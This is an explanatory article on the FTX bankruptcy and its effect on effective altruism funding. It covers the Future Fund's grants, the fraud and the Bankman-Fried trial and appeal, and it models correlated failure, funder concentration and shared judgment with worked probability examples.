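# The FTX collapse as a case of correlated failure in the effective altruism community

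## Effective altruism, FTX and the Future Fund up to November 2022

FTX, founded by Sam Bankman-Fried in 2019, was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. It went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, about $8 billion short of what it owed its customers. By then Bankman-Fried had become one of the largest donors to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. The Future Fund, a grantmaking body that he and three colleagues financed, stopped paying grants that week. Charities and researchers who had never traded on FTX lost income they were counting on at the same time. This makes the collapse a case of correlated failure, in which failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

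### Effective altruism and its causes

EA took shape around 2010, mostly among philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Its members focused first on global poverty. They asked how much good a donation does and concluded that charities differ so widely that the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift. They then compared whole fields of work, which they call causes, in the same way. A cause ranks high if the problem is large, few people work on it, and more money or effort would make a real difference.

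Many members apply this way of ranking problems to the far future and arrive at longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If humanity survives for a long time, most of the people who will ever live have not yet been born, and longtermists hold that their interests count as much as those of people alive now. An event that ended humanity or permanently ruined its prospects would then do far more harm than the immediate deaths alone. Critics reply that nobody can foresee the effects of present actions so far ahead, or that people alive now have a stronger claim to help.

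Longtermists give special weight to the risks from engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety is the effort to keep increasingly capable AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research on making these systems reliably do what people intend, as well as work on law, policy and the conduct of AI companies. In 2022, much of this work was done by small nonprofits and individual researchers who had nothing to sell and so depended on grants.

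Effective altruists also promoted earning to give as a way to fund grants. It means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Advocates reasoned that a person who takes a charity job usually displaces another applicant who would have done it nearly as well, whereas a trader who gives away half of a large salary can pay for work that would not otherwise happen. They added the condition that the job itself must not do serious harm.

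A few organisations were central to the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran conferences and supported local groups, and 80,000 Hours gave career advice. Both were legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the UK and the US. The largest grantmaker was Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

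### Bankman-Fried, Alameda and FTX

Bankman-Fried, born in 1992, was the best-known person to try earning to give. According to the launch announcement by FTX Future Fund (2022), he decided to do so at age 20, when he was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After graduating in 2014, he joined Jane Street, a trading firm in New York, and gave about half his salary to charity. He left in September 2017, moved to Berkeley, California, and spent two months as CEA's director of development.

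That November he founded Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrency with its own and borrowed money. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, also came from CEA. Early capital came from the billionaire programmer Jaan Tallinn and the investor Luke Ding. Several of the first employees also belonged to the EA community, which the firm later helped fund.

Alameda's first well-known success was an arbitrage trade in early 2018, when Bitcoin sold for more in Japan than in the United States. The firm bought in the United States and sold in Japan, moving up to $25 million a day. The trade became part of the story of how Bankman-Fried got rich, but it probably contributed little to his wealth. A former employee, commenting in November 2022 on the letter in which Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues resigned from the Future Fund, guessed that the trade had earned between $10 million and $30 million.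 By the same account, bad trades and mismanagement had wiped out nearly all of the profit before a large group of staff fell out with Bankman-Fried and left in 2018. This is one person's recollection, and they described their own opinion of Bankman-Fried as among the most negative in the company.

FTX opened in May 2019. Bankman-Fried conceived it partly as a source of revenue for Alameda, which traded heavily on FTX and so gave other customers someone to trade with. FTX also issued its own digital token, FTT. The company moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021. A month later Bankman-Fried gave up the title of chief executive at Alameda, and two traders, Caroline Ellison and Sam Trabucco, took over jointly. Although the two companies now had separate management on paper, he still owned about 90 percent of Alameda and controlled both.

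How sincere Bankman-Fried was about giving the profits away is still disputed. Days after the bankruptcy, he agreed in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk of ethics had been "mostly a front", but he later said he had meant corporate social responsibility and similar fashions, not effective altruism. His donations while working at Jane Street suggest that he did not invent the whole commitment for publicity, since he was an unknown trader then and had little to gain from publicity. They are much weaker evidence of his motives once he was running an exchange.

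### The Future Fund

According to a page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the FTX Foundation was created in February 2021. Its first projects included a programme to offset FTX's carbon emissions and a fellowship to build up an EA community in the Bahamas. The Future Fund, its longtermist arm, was much bigger. On 28 February 2022 the fund announced that it planned to spend more than $100 million that year and "in principle up to $1B", according to the text reproduced by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog (2022). By September it had committed about $160 million.

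The fund's published list of interests included the safe development of AI, biological catastrophe, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself, which the team said were in no order of priority. It most wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The fund asked applicants how much money their project could productively use at its maximum scale, and founders of new organisations had to send a one-minute video that followed the guidelines of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor in start-ups. The fund also wanted to pay professionals, academics and students to switch to work that served the long-term future.

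Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had overseen grants at Open Philanthropy, was chief executive. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan worked with him from the start, and Avital Balwit joined later. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of EA, was an adviser, although the launch announcement listed him as a member of the team.

Money reached grantees by three routes:

- **Open call.** Anyone could apply, including individuals. The first round opened at the launch and closed three weeks later, on 21 March, after about 1,700 applications. There was never a second.
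- **Regranting.** The fund gave chosen individuals a budget from which they recommended grants on its behalf. A regrantor could back people whom the staff had never met.
- **Staff-led grants.** The team found projects itself and negotiated with them directly.

Beckstead's team presented one year of such grants as a test of funding models, most of them "highly decentralized". Another idea was to recruit founders for projects that nobody had yet proposed. Decentralisation is appealing because many people, each knowing a different part of a field, will notice opportunities that a small office would miss. But only the choice of grants was decentralised. The same donors funded every route. Bankman-Fried was the main one, and the FTX Future Fund announcement named Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as the other major contributors. All four were executives of FTX or Alameda, and their fortunes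 depended on those two companies.

One reader of the announcement feared that a small team, judging so many short proposals so quickly, would rely on applicants' reputations and favour elite universities and known EA organisations. Administrators at several University of California campuses asked for the foundation's address, full name and charitable status, and the Irvine campus reported that it could not confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity under US law. Proof of tax status would not have revealed what was happening to deposits at the exchange, so this was not a missed warning of fraud.

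### How FTX failed

An exchange that holds all its customers' assets can survive a rush of withdrawals by returning them. FTX could not, because a large part of its customers' deposits was at Alameda, in violation of FTX's terms of service.

The money had moved in two ways. FTX let many traders borrow against collateral, and its software automatically sold their positions if the collateral lost too much value. Alameda had a practically unlimited line of credit, posted no collateral for it and was exempt from the automatic sales. Bankman-Fried acknowledged at his trial that Alameda had borrowed around $2 billion in this way. The second way began earlier, before FTX had its own bank account. Customers deposited dollars by sending them to accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent them. FTX recorded this debt, which grew to about $8 billion, separately from Alameda's main trading account.

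Alameda took heavy losses when cryptocurrency prices fell in May and June 2022, and it used FTX customers' money to help repay its own loans. The assets it could offer against its debt to FTX were largely FTT, which was very poor security. FTT had value only as long as people trusted FTX, and so few tokens traded each day that nobody could sell a large holding near the quoted price. If FTX ever needed to call on Alameda's assets, the need itself would destroy much of their value.

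On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that FTT made up about 40 percent of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets. A few days later Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, some 23 million tokens then worth about $529 million. Ellison publicly offered to buy them at $22 each. Traders guessed from the offer that Alameda had loans that would go bad if the price fell below that level, and the price kept falling. FTX customers withdrew about $6 billion.

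On 8 November, after FTX ran out of available cash, Binance signed a non-binding agreement to buy it, and FTT lost 80 percent of its value that day. Binance pulled out on 9 November, citing reports of mishandled customer funds. FTX's balance sheet from about this time showed $9 billion in liabilities against $900 million in assets that it could sell quickly. Much of the rest was in thinly traded tokens, including FTT, and stakes in private companies. On 10 November the Bahamian securities regulator froze the assets of FTX's local subsidiary. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than 100 affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, and Bankman-Fried resigned. His successor, John J. Ray III, who had overseen the liquidation of the energy company Enron, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

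The Future Fund's team (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Balwit, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill) resigned together on 10 November, before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and published their resignation letter on the EA Forum. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that financed the fund. They also condemned any deception FTX's leaders may have engaged in.

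Later in the letter, Beckstead and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. They gave an email address for questions and promised to answer as best they could in a personal capacity, since they no longer worked at the fund. They did not list the grants in doubt or say whether grantees could safely spend money that had already arrived. People with rent and salaries to pay needed to know that within days.

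### The criminal case

Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022, and the Bahamas soon extradited him to the United States to face trial. Ellison, Wang and Singh, the other three named donors to the FTX Foundation, pleaded guilty and testified that he had directed them to commit fraud. Bankman-Fried argued that he had made mistakes but had not intended to defraud anyone, and that he had learned only in the autumn of 2022 how much customer money Alameda had taken through its bank accounts. On 2 November 2023 a jury in Manhattan found him guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.

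Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried on 28 March 2024 to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Larry Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, Associated Press, 2026). He refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for the chance that some of them would get money back.

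That chance became the centre of the appeal. Some of FTX's investments rose greatly in value after the bankruptcy, above all a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and the proceeds helped to repay customers. Bankman-Fried argued that FTX had been solvent all along and that Kaplan should have let him show the jury that his investments were sound. The federal appeals court in Manhattan rejected this on 12 June 2026. The judges relied on a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*, under which a person who obtains money by a material lie commits fraud even without intending to leave the victim poorer (Molly White, *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*). They wrote that the fraud on customers was complete once their money went to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied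 by federal court*, 2026).

Bankman-Fried had also wanted to tell the jury that lawyers were involved in FTX's affairs. White reports that the appeals court upheld Judge Kaplan's limits on that testimony because the lawyers had not known all the relevant facts. The court also upheld the forfeiture.

Bankman-Fried then petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asks the justices to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a prosecution of this kind, and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine. The petition was still pending in late October, when EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gave 16 November as the deadline for the government's response. White had called the odds of the Court taking such a case slim. Bankman-Fried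 has also applied to President Trump for a pardon, but of a type that takes effect only after a sentence is complete. It would restore rights such as voting but not shorten his time in prison.

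## How a shared funder or a shared judgment makes failures coincide

If one donor funds both a laboratory that studies pandemics and a group that trains AI safety researchers, losing that donor could ruin both in the same week. They otherwise have little in common that could do so. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, a set of university lecture slides, defines it by a single shared cause and a coupling factor through which that cause reaches several items at about the same time. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same definition for software in digital control systems, where backup units can all fail together.

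If two emergency pumps are in the same basement, one flood can stop both. The flood is the shared cause, and the pumps' shared location is the coupling factor. Moving one pump upstairs doesn't make floods less likely, but a flood will then stop only the other pump. In the FTX case, the shared cause was the exchange's insolvency, and the coupling factor was each grantee's reliance on money that FTX had yet to pay. A grantee with a year's income in the bank was less tightly coupled to FTX, although FTX was just as likely to fail.

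### The arithmetic of a shared funder

Suppose that each of n organisations has a probability p of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is np, whether or not the failures are linked. What the links change is the spread around that average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two organisations' failures: 0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number failing is then

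np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If n organisations each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two failures is ρ, then each organisation adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of failures, and each pair adds a further 2ρp(1 − p). *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) gives the components of this formula for a bank whose borrowers may default together. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, so in a large group even a small correlation adds more to the variance than all the individual terms combined.

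The term in square brackets also gives an effective number of independent organisations:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is the number of unconnected organisations whose failure rate would vary as much as that of the n connected ones. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many organisations join.

Suppose 100 organisations each have a 10% chance of failing in a year. If their failures are independent, the number that fail has a standard deviation of 3, and the chance of 50 or more failures is about six in a trillion trillion.

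Now suppose half of each organisation's 10% chance of failure comes from a funder that supports all 100 and has a 5% chance of collapsing. They all fail if the funder collapses, and each has about a 5.3% chance of failing for its own reasons if the funder survives, so the total is still 10%. Reliability engineers would call this a beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains that the beta factor is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from the common cause, which here is one half. The correlation between any two organisations' failures is about 0.47, close to the beta factor. Expected failures are still 10, but the standard deviation is now about 21, and the share of the 100 organisations that fails varies as much as it would among about two independent ones. With the same funder, the equivalent number of independent organisations would be 1.9 for a group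 of ten and 2.1 for a group of a thousand.

The table adds a case in which four independent funders, each with the same 5% risk of collapse, support 25 organisations apiece.

| Where the 10% risk comes from | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Effective number of organisations | Chance of 50 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each organisation's own troubles | 10 | 3 | 100 | practically zero |
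| Half from one funder shared by all | 10 | 21 | 2 | 5% |
| Half from four funders with 25 organisations each | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1.4% |

In most years, a community with one funder looks safer than the independent community. As long as the funder survives, about five organisations fail a year, half as many as in the independent community. There is a 60% chance that ten years pass without a collapse. Anyone who estimated the risk from ten such years would get half the true figure and see no sign that failures cluster. The Future Fund lasted less than nine months, so its grantees had almost no record from which to judge the risk.

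How bad the worst years are depends on how the organisations are connected, as well as on the correlation between their failures. Fontana and colleagues took 100 borrowers, each with a 1.7% chance of default and a correlation of one half, and asked how many defaults a bank must allow for to be covered with 99% probability. The answer ranged from 1 to 93, depending on the form of the dependence. The funder example also changes if the funder, which either survives or collapses, is replaced by a shared condition that varies by degree, such as the general state of philanthropy, chosen so that p and ρ stay the same. With one standard choice (a beta distribution), the chance of 50 or more failures rises from 5% to about 8%, while the chance that all 100 fail drops from 5% to about 0.1%.

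### Counting funders

A similar formula measures how concentrated the money is. Square each funder's share of the total, add the squares, and divide one by the result. This is the effective number of funders:

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … )

The effective number of funders is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of funding. Four equal funders count as 4, but four with shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent count as about 2.4. Economists use the same sum of squares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration. The sum is useful here because, if funders are equally likely to collapse and do so independently, the variance of the share of money lost is proportional to it.

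The formula's weakness is that it assumes funders fail independently. If the FTX Foundation's four major donors had given equal amounts, the formula would have counted four funders, even though FTX's failure was bound to ruin them all at once. A sensible count therefore adds up the shares of all funders whose wealth has the same source before squaring the total.

The formula also leaves out how the money is divided among recipients. Suppose again that there are four equal funders, but that every organisation gets a quarter of its income from each. No single collapse can now wipe out an organisation's whole budget, but there is about a 19% chance in a given year that at least one funder collapses and every organisation loses at least a quarter of its income at once. If they all have enough reserves to survive losing a quarter, this arrangement is much safer than each organisation relying on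 one funder. If their reserves are so small that the loss would close them all, it is worse than sharing a single funder, because any of four collapses could now do so.

Whole fields also relied on donors other than FTX. *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, an EA Forum post from November 2022, warned of the risks to groups that raise money for effective charities of relying on a single funder, Open Philanthropy.

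### When the spread matters

All three rows of the table have the same expected number of failures. Someone who cares only about the average, and for whom every failure is equally bad however many others happen that year, has no reason to prefer one row to another.

Correlation between failures matters once the total harm rises faster than the number of failures. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) gives the general result for loans, which is that losses become larger "in convex order" when defaults depend more strongly on a common factor. This means that the average loss is unchanged, but any penalty that grows more than proportionally with the loss will be at least as high on average, and usually higher.

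Rescue is the clearest example. If other donors can save up to 20 failing organisations a year, the independent community loses about one organisation every 800 years on average. The community with one shared funder loses 80 in the year that funder collapses, which averages out to four a year. Yet the expected number of organisations needing rescue each year is ten in both communities. The comparison also understates the concentrated community's losses, because it assumes that other donors can still give as much in the year the funder collapses.

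Simultaneous closures can also drive more staff out of the field. When one research group closes, similar groups can hire its people and keep much of their knowledge in the field, but when half the groups close together, few of the rest are hiring. Staff who need an income take jobs elsewhere, and some will have settled there by the time funding returns. Fixed costs also make one large loss worse than many small ones. An organisation that loses 5% of its income every year can trim its plans. One that loses all its income once in twenty years loses the same amount on average, but it also has to break leases, abandon studies and later pay to start again.

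*If Professional Investors Missed This* points out that FTX's planned donations were a far larger part of the EA "portfolio" than FTX was of any big investor's holdings, and that such investors did not rely on the health of any one company. A fund that holds many risky stakes expects some of them to go to zero. The fraud could therefore be a bearable loss for a fund that had invested in FTX but an emergency for a charity that had invested nothing.

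The table does not settle whether to accept a large donor's money, because it holds the expected number of failures fixed, and a new donor can change that number. Many projects exist only because the donor appeared and would certainly have failed without the money, so a 5% risk of losing everything at once may be worth accepting. This argument seems right, and it is strongest for spending that leaves nothing to maintain, such as a prize or a piece of equipment, where the donor's collapse ends only future gifts. It is much weaker for someone who gave up a secure job for a two-year grant, because that person can end up worse off than if the donor had never existed. The same is true of a recipient that faces a clawback, a demand by the bankrupt company's estate for money the company paid out before it failed. The argument therefore justifies taking a large donor's money, but not hiring and planning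 as though the donor could not fail.

### One judgment used by many

People who rely on the same assessment of a donor can also fail together, even if no money passes between them. Suppose a donor is a fraud, and 20 parties each have a 10% chance of discovering it when they look into him. If their checks are independent, the chance that all 20 miss the fraud is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If all 20 rely on one check of the same quality, the chance is 90%. Each party is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so no party could tell from its own record which case it was in.

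Voting theorists use a model between these extremes, in which each person follows an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as everyone else, the correlation between any two people's judgments is π². If the 20 checks fit this model and each party defers half the time, the correlation is only 0.25, but the chance that everyone misses the fraud rises from 12% to 32%.

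Much of the theory of shared judgment grew out of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It states that if voters choose between two answers, judge independently, and are each right more than half of the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Krishna Ladha extended it in 1992 to voters whose errors are correlated. In the form that Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give, the majority is right with a probability of at least

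d² / (σ² + d²)

Here d is the margin by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the votes, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, including the covariance of every pair of votes. Positive correlation raises σ² and so weakens the guarantee.

With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, Ladha's formula guarantees a correct majority at least 81% of the time, and the true figure is about 98%. With a correlation of 0.25, the guarantee falls to 14%, and adding voters barely raises it. This is only a lower limit, and the real figure can be much higher. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with the same competence and the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. In the opinion-leader model, if voters defer to the leader half of the time, the majority of a large group sides with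 the leader, right or wrong, so it is correct 60% of the time, no better than one person. Under Karge's condition, a large group at this level of competence escapes the leader's errors only if each voter defers less than one time in six, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.03.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. AI models are not philanthropists, so the 0.39 figure is not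 an estimate for EA. But a person who heard nine such opinions in turn would probably think the case very strong. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had reached a similar conclusion mathematically: the upper bounds on what dependent sources can jointly reveal "tend to be remarkably low".

Deference can still be reasonable. Twenty small charities that each hire an accountant to examine the same donor are paying twenty times for much the same work. Arrhenius and Markström compare one person who has a fixed amount of time to study a question with three people who each have a third of that time. If competence grows steadily with time and everyone learns at the same rate, the single person does better until there is enough time for all three to master the question. A shared check can therefore be the best use of limited effort,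 provided the effort saved goes into that check. A single investigator would need an 88% chance of finding the fraud to match the chance that at least one of 20 independent parties finds it. The danger is that nobody investigates, because each party takes the others' confidence as a sign that somebody already has.

Independent people can also miss the same thing because they all see the same evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no evidence available to outsiders would reveal the fraud, and otherwise each of the 20 has a 20% chance of finding it. Each person's overall chance is still 10%, and nobody defers to anybody, yet all 20 miss it about 51% of the time. A community's failure to spot a fraud is therefore weak evidence that its members were copying one another. Arrhenius and Markström note that negative correlation, where one person tends to be right when another is wrong, improves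 the guarantee of a majority's accuracy. Two people will probably do better if one reads a donor's accounts and the other interviews former employees than if both read the accounts.

Juries are an imperfect model because nobody decides by majority vote whether a donor is a fraud. If only two of 20 people found something wrong, a vote would clear the donor. The 12% figure holds only if one discovery is enough, which requires the person who makes it to speak up and the others to believe it. But a community that acts on every accusation will also act against honest donors. If each of 20 checkers wrongly suspects an honest donor 2% of the time, about a third of honest donors will face at least one accusation. Members then have some reason to discount a lone critic, so they may ignore a true warning even though the checks were independent.

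### Three channels and what each predicts

Harm from FTX could reach EA organisations by three routes, and each should leave different traces in the evidence.

Common exposure is the direct loss of money from a source that many organisations depend on. If this was the main reason failures coincided, each organisation's losses should have been proportional to the FTX money it was counting on, relative to its budget and reserves. Losses should have begun in November 2022, when payments stopped, and organisations that expected nothing from FTX should have lost nothing. Grant records would show how much of each field's money came from FTX. If organisations heavily funded by FTX did no worse than others, that would count against this explanation, unless rescue funding accounted for it.

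Contagion occurs when one damaged party passes harm on to another that did not depend on FTX. Grantees who lost their FTX money apply to the remaining funders, so applicants who never dealt with FTX face more competition. A scandal associated with the whole movement may put off donors and recruits throughout it. Legal costs can spread from one project to others housed in the same charity. If contagion occurred, organisations that took no FTX money would also be harmed. This harm would come later than the direct losses and be worst for those with the closest ties to damaged organisations.

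Contagion is easy to confuse with a different common exposure. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies had been falling for much of 2022, which reduced the wealth of donors who had no connection to FTX. If an organisation without FTX grants had been losing income since the spring, falling markets are the more likely explanation. A sudden drop after November, concentrated among groups that the public associates with EA, would point to contagion.

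A shared judgment would leave the whole community unprepared. Organisations that expected large FTX grants had far more reason than others to examine the donor, build reserves and plan for the loss of the money. If each had judged the risk for itself, some would have done so, and the most exposed would have done the most. If they all relied on the same favourable assessment, even the most exposed would have prepared little, and people with no FTX money would have made the same mistake in other ways, such as recommending jobs at the exchange or holding up its founder as an example. Organisations that checked independently but had poor evidence could also have failed in this way, so outcomes alone can't show whether the judgment was shared. Establishing that requires testimony about who checked, what they looked at and whose word the others took.

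The routes can also reinforce one another. Two organisations might have equal FTX grants, but one trusts the donor completely and hires against the full amount, while the other keeps six months' salaries in reserve. A missed payment may close the first but merely delay the second. The closure would seem to result only from the lost money, although a judgment about the donor also helped cause it.

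## Grant and wealth records: how much of the money came from FTX

If shared exposure to FTX explains why EA organisations got into trouble together, FTX must have supplied a large share of their income, or been about to. The Future Fund published its grant totals while it was making grants, before anyone had a reason to play down the connection. Estimates of FTX's share of all EA money are much rougher, because most of that money was in company shares that the donors had not yet sold.

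### What the Future Fund committed

In June 2022, FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon. By 1 September the total was $160 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), so it grew over the summer by about the amount the fund already had in preparation in June. *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of public grant records, counted $2.6 billion in EA grants since 2012. The Future Fund had committed the equivalent of 6 percent of that in six months.

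The June figures break down as follows.

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | $560,000 |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | $1 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | $260,000 |
| Support for exceptional people | 18 | $10 million | $560,000 |
| Everything else | 77 | $38 million | $490,000 |

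AI had the most grants, 76, but only 15 percent of the money. Regrantors recommended 60 of them, and many regrants were small sums for one person, such as $42,600 for a researcher's salary and computing costs. Across all areas, the 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million, while the 119 grants below $50,000 totaled about $2 million. Cancelling all 119 would barely have changed the fund's total, but it could have left more people without an income than cancelling one large grant. Dollar shares are therefore a poor guide to how many people FTX's failure could hurt, especially in AI safety.

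The AI figure had grown by the time FTX failed. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 summary of reporting by The New York Times, puts Future Fund money for AI safety at $30 million, nearly a fifth of the September total. It also says that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was for shares in Anthropic, so counting the whole sum as AI safety grants would overstate them almost eighteenfold.

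The Future Fund's own total also includes investments of $10 million in HelixNano, a start-up developing a COVID-19 vaccine, and $1 million in Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. Without them, the June total is about $121 million.

The published totals of $132 million and $160 million do not separate money already paid from money still owed, so neither is the amount that FTX paid out. Kahn reports that the fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research publisher, whose trustees turned the money down after making their own checks. Other donations from Bankman-Fried came in instalments. The news organisation ProPublica had a $5 million grant from his family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, but most of the payments were not due until 2023 and 2024.

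### Money that people expected

Some of the money people were counting on never appeared in a grant list. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors to use between April and October 2022. By mid-June they had used $31 million, and over half of them had not yet made a grant. Someone in talks with a regrantor might have had good reason to expect money but nothing in writing. The fund also paid regrantors partly based on whether it later funded the projects they had started, so the recipient of a small first grant could reasonably hope for a larger one.

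FTX money also reached charities through intermediaries. The largest grant in the June update, $15 million, went to Longview Philanthropy, which was to distribute it to projects on nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist causes. Organisations funded by Longview could therefore lose income when FTX failed, even if they had never dealt with FTX. GiveWell, which recommends health and poverty charities, received $1.5 million in February 2022 through the New Venture Fund, a charity that administered the FTX Foundation's project.

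Informal expectations went well beyond any of these sums. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) supposed in May that the Future Fund would give $300 million that year. He calculated that this would still be $1.2 billion less than Bankman-Fried's and Wang's wealth would earn in a year at a 5 percent return. He concluded that EA should create projects able to absorb far more money and worry less about frugality, but warned that most proposals would still be rejected. If someone left a job to develop such a project and had not yet applied for a grant, their loss would not appear in FTX's accounts or anyone else's.

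### Grants to organisations close to the fund

Two of the fund's biggest grants went to organisations with ties to its team. The fund committed $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism for conferences, student groups and online resources. MacAskill had paid the centre's first staff from his savings, and Bankman-Fried had briefly worked there. The other grant went to Longview, whose website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers, Kahn reports. Together the two grants made up 22 percent of the money in the June update and 40 percent of what the fund's staff gave on their own initiative.

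These ties are not evidence that anyone profited. EA was a small field, and a funder looking for established longtermist organisations would have had trouble avoiding people it knew. The fund's staff had also expected that other donors would otherwise have paid for most of the best projects the staff found themselves. But the ties made it harder for these recipients to get an independent view of FTX, since an adviser to both a charity and its donor can't give the charity a second opinion on the donor.

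The Centre was heavily exposed to FTX even though it was an established organisation. The FTX grant was worth about half the £23 million in assets that its UK charity had reported in mid-2021. In its filings, the charity listed "loss of major donors" as a significant risk, which it hoped to manage through better systems and financial forecasting.

### FTX's share of EA money

Jack Lewars, who ran the fundraising charity One for the World, wrote in November 2022 that the founders of FTX and Alameda held about 35 percent of the funding available to EA, and that FTX was forecast to make 28 to 40 percent of longtermist grants that year. He also wrote that about 85 percent of expected funding came from two sources, which depended on two or three highly volatile assets.

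The 35 and 85 percent figures match the estimates in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). In that article, 80,000 Hours estimated that $46.1 billion was committed to EA, with $22.5 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna and $16.5 billion from the FTX team, and warned that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. The FTX estimate relied on a private funding round in July 2021 that valued the company at $18 billion. The founders owned most of the shares, so the price would probably have crashed if they had tried to sell a large part of them. The investors who set that price also did not know how FTX was using its customers' money. The 35 percent therefore measures what people thought they could count on, and much of that money was never available to give.

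The range of 28 to 40 percent is a forecast of grants. It assumes that the Future Fund would give $100 million, smaller longtermist donors $54 million, and Open Philanthropy either $200 million or $100 million. But $100 million was the Future Fund's minimum target. Using the $160 million it had committed by September instead, and keeping the other guesses, raises FTX's share to between 39 and 51 percent. That is probably too high, since it counts all of the fund's commitments, including investments, as longtermist grants.

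The FTX Future Fund's $160 million was about a sixth of all EA giving in 2022, based on figures from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports more than $650 million in recommended grants that year. GiveWell's forecasts imply another $150 million to $250 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy.

FTX's founders had only just begun to give on a large scale, so their share of the wealth was about twice their share of the grants. EA as a whole therefore lost far more expected income than current income in the bankruptcy. Charities distributing malaria nets had little direct exposure, but longtermist organisations were in a worse position than EA as a whole because the fund may already have been providing close to half of the new grants in their field.

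The effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares, gives a rough idea of how concentrated the funding was. If Open Philanthropy had 50 percent of the money, FTX had 35 percent, and fifteen other donors had 1 percent each, the squared shares would add up to 0.25 + 0.1225 + 0.0015 = 0.374, and the effective number would be about 2.7. The money would be as concentrated as if fewer than three donors had equal shares. The estimates by 80,000 Hours also give about 2.7 if each line of its table counts as one funder.

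This number is only illustrative, because it combines estimates made in different ways. The two large shares are based on the market value of companies. For small donors, 80,000 Hours either converted expected future gifts into a present value or took the total pledged and guessed how many people would keep their pledges.

MacAskill saw regranting as a partial remedy for concentrated funding, since someone with an unusual idea could approach many regrantors with different views. But it did not raise the effective number of funders, because one fund still supplied all the regrantors' budgets.

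### How the 2022 market fall hit both large donors

The 2.7 figure is also based on the assumption that Open Philanthropy and FTX would get into trouble independently. Moskovitz's wealth came mostly from two companies he co-founded, Meta (Facebook's parent company) and the software company Asana. The 2022 market fall affected EA funders months before FTX failed.

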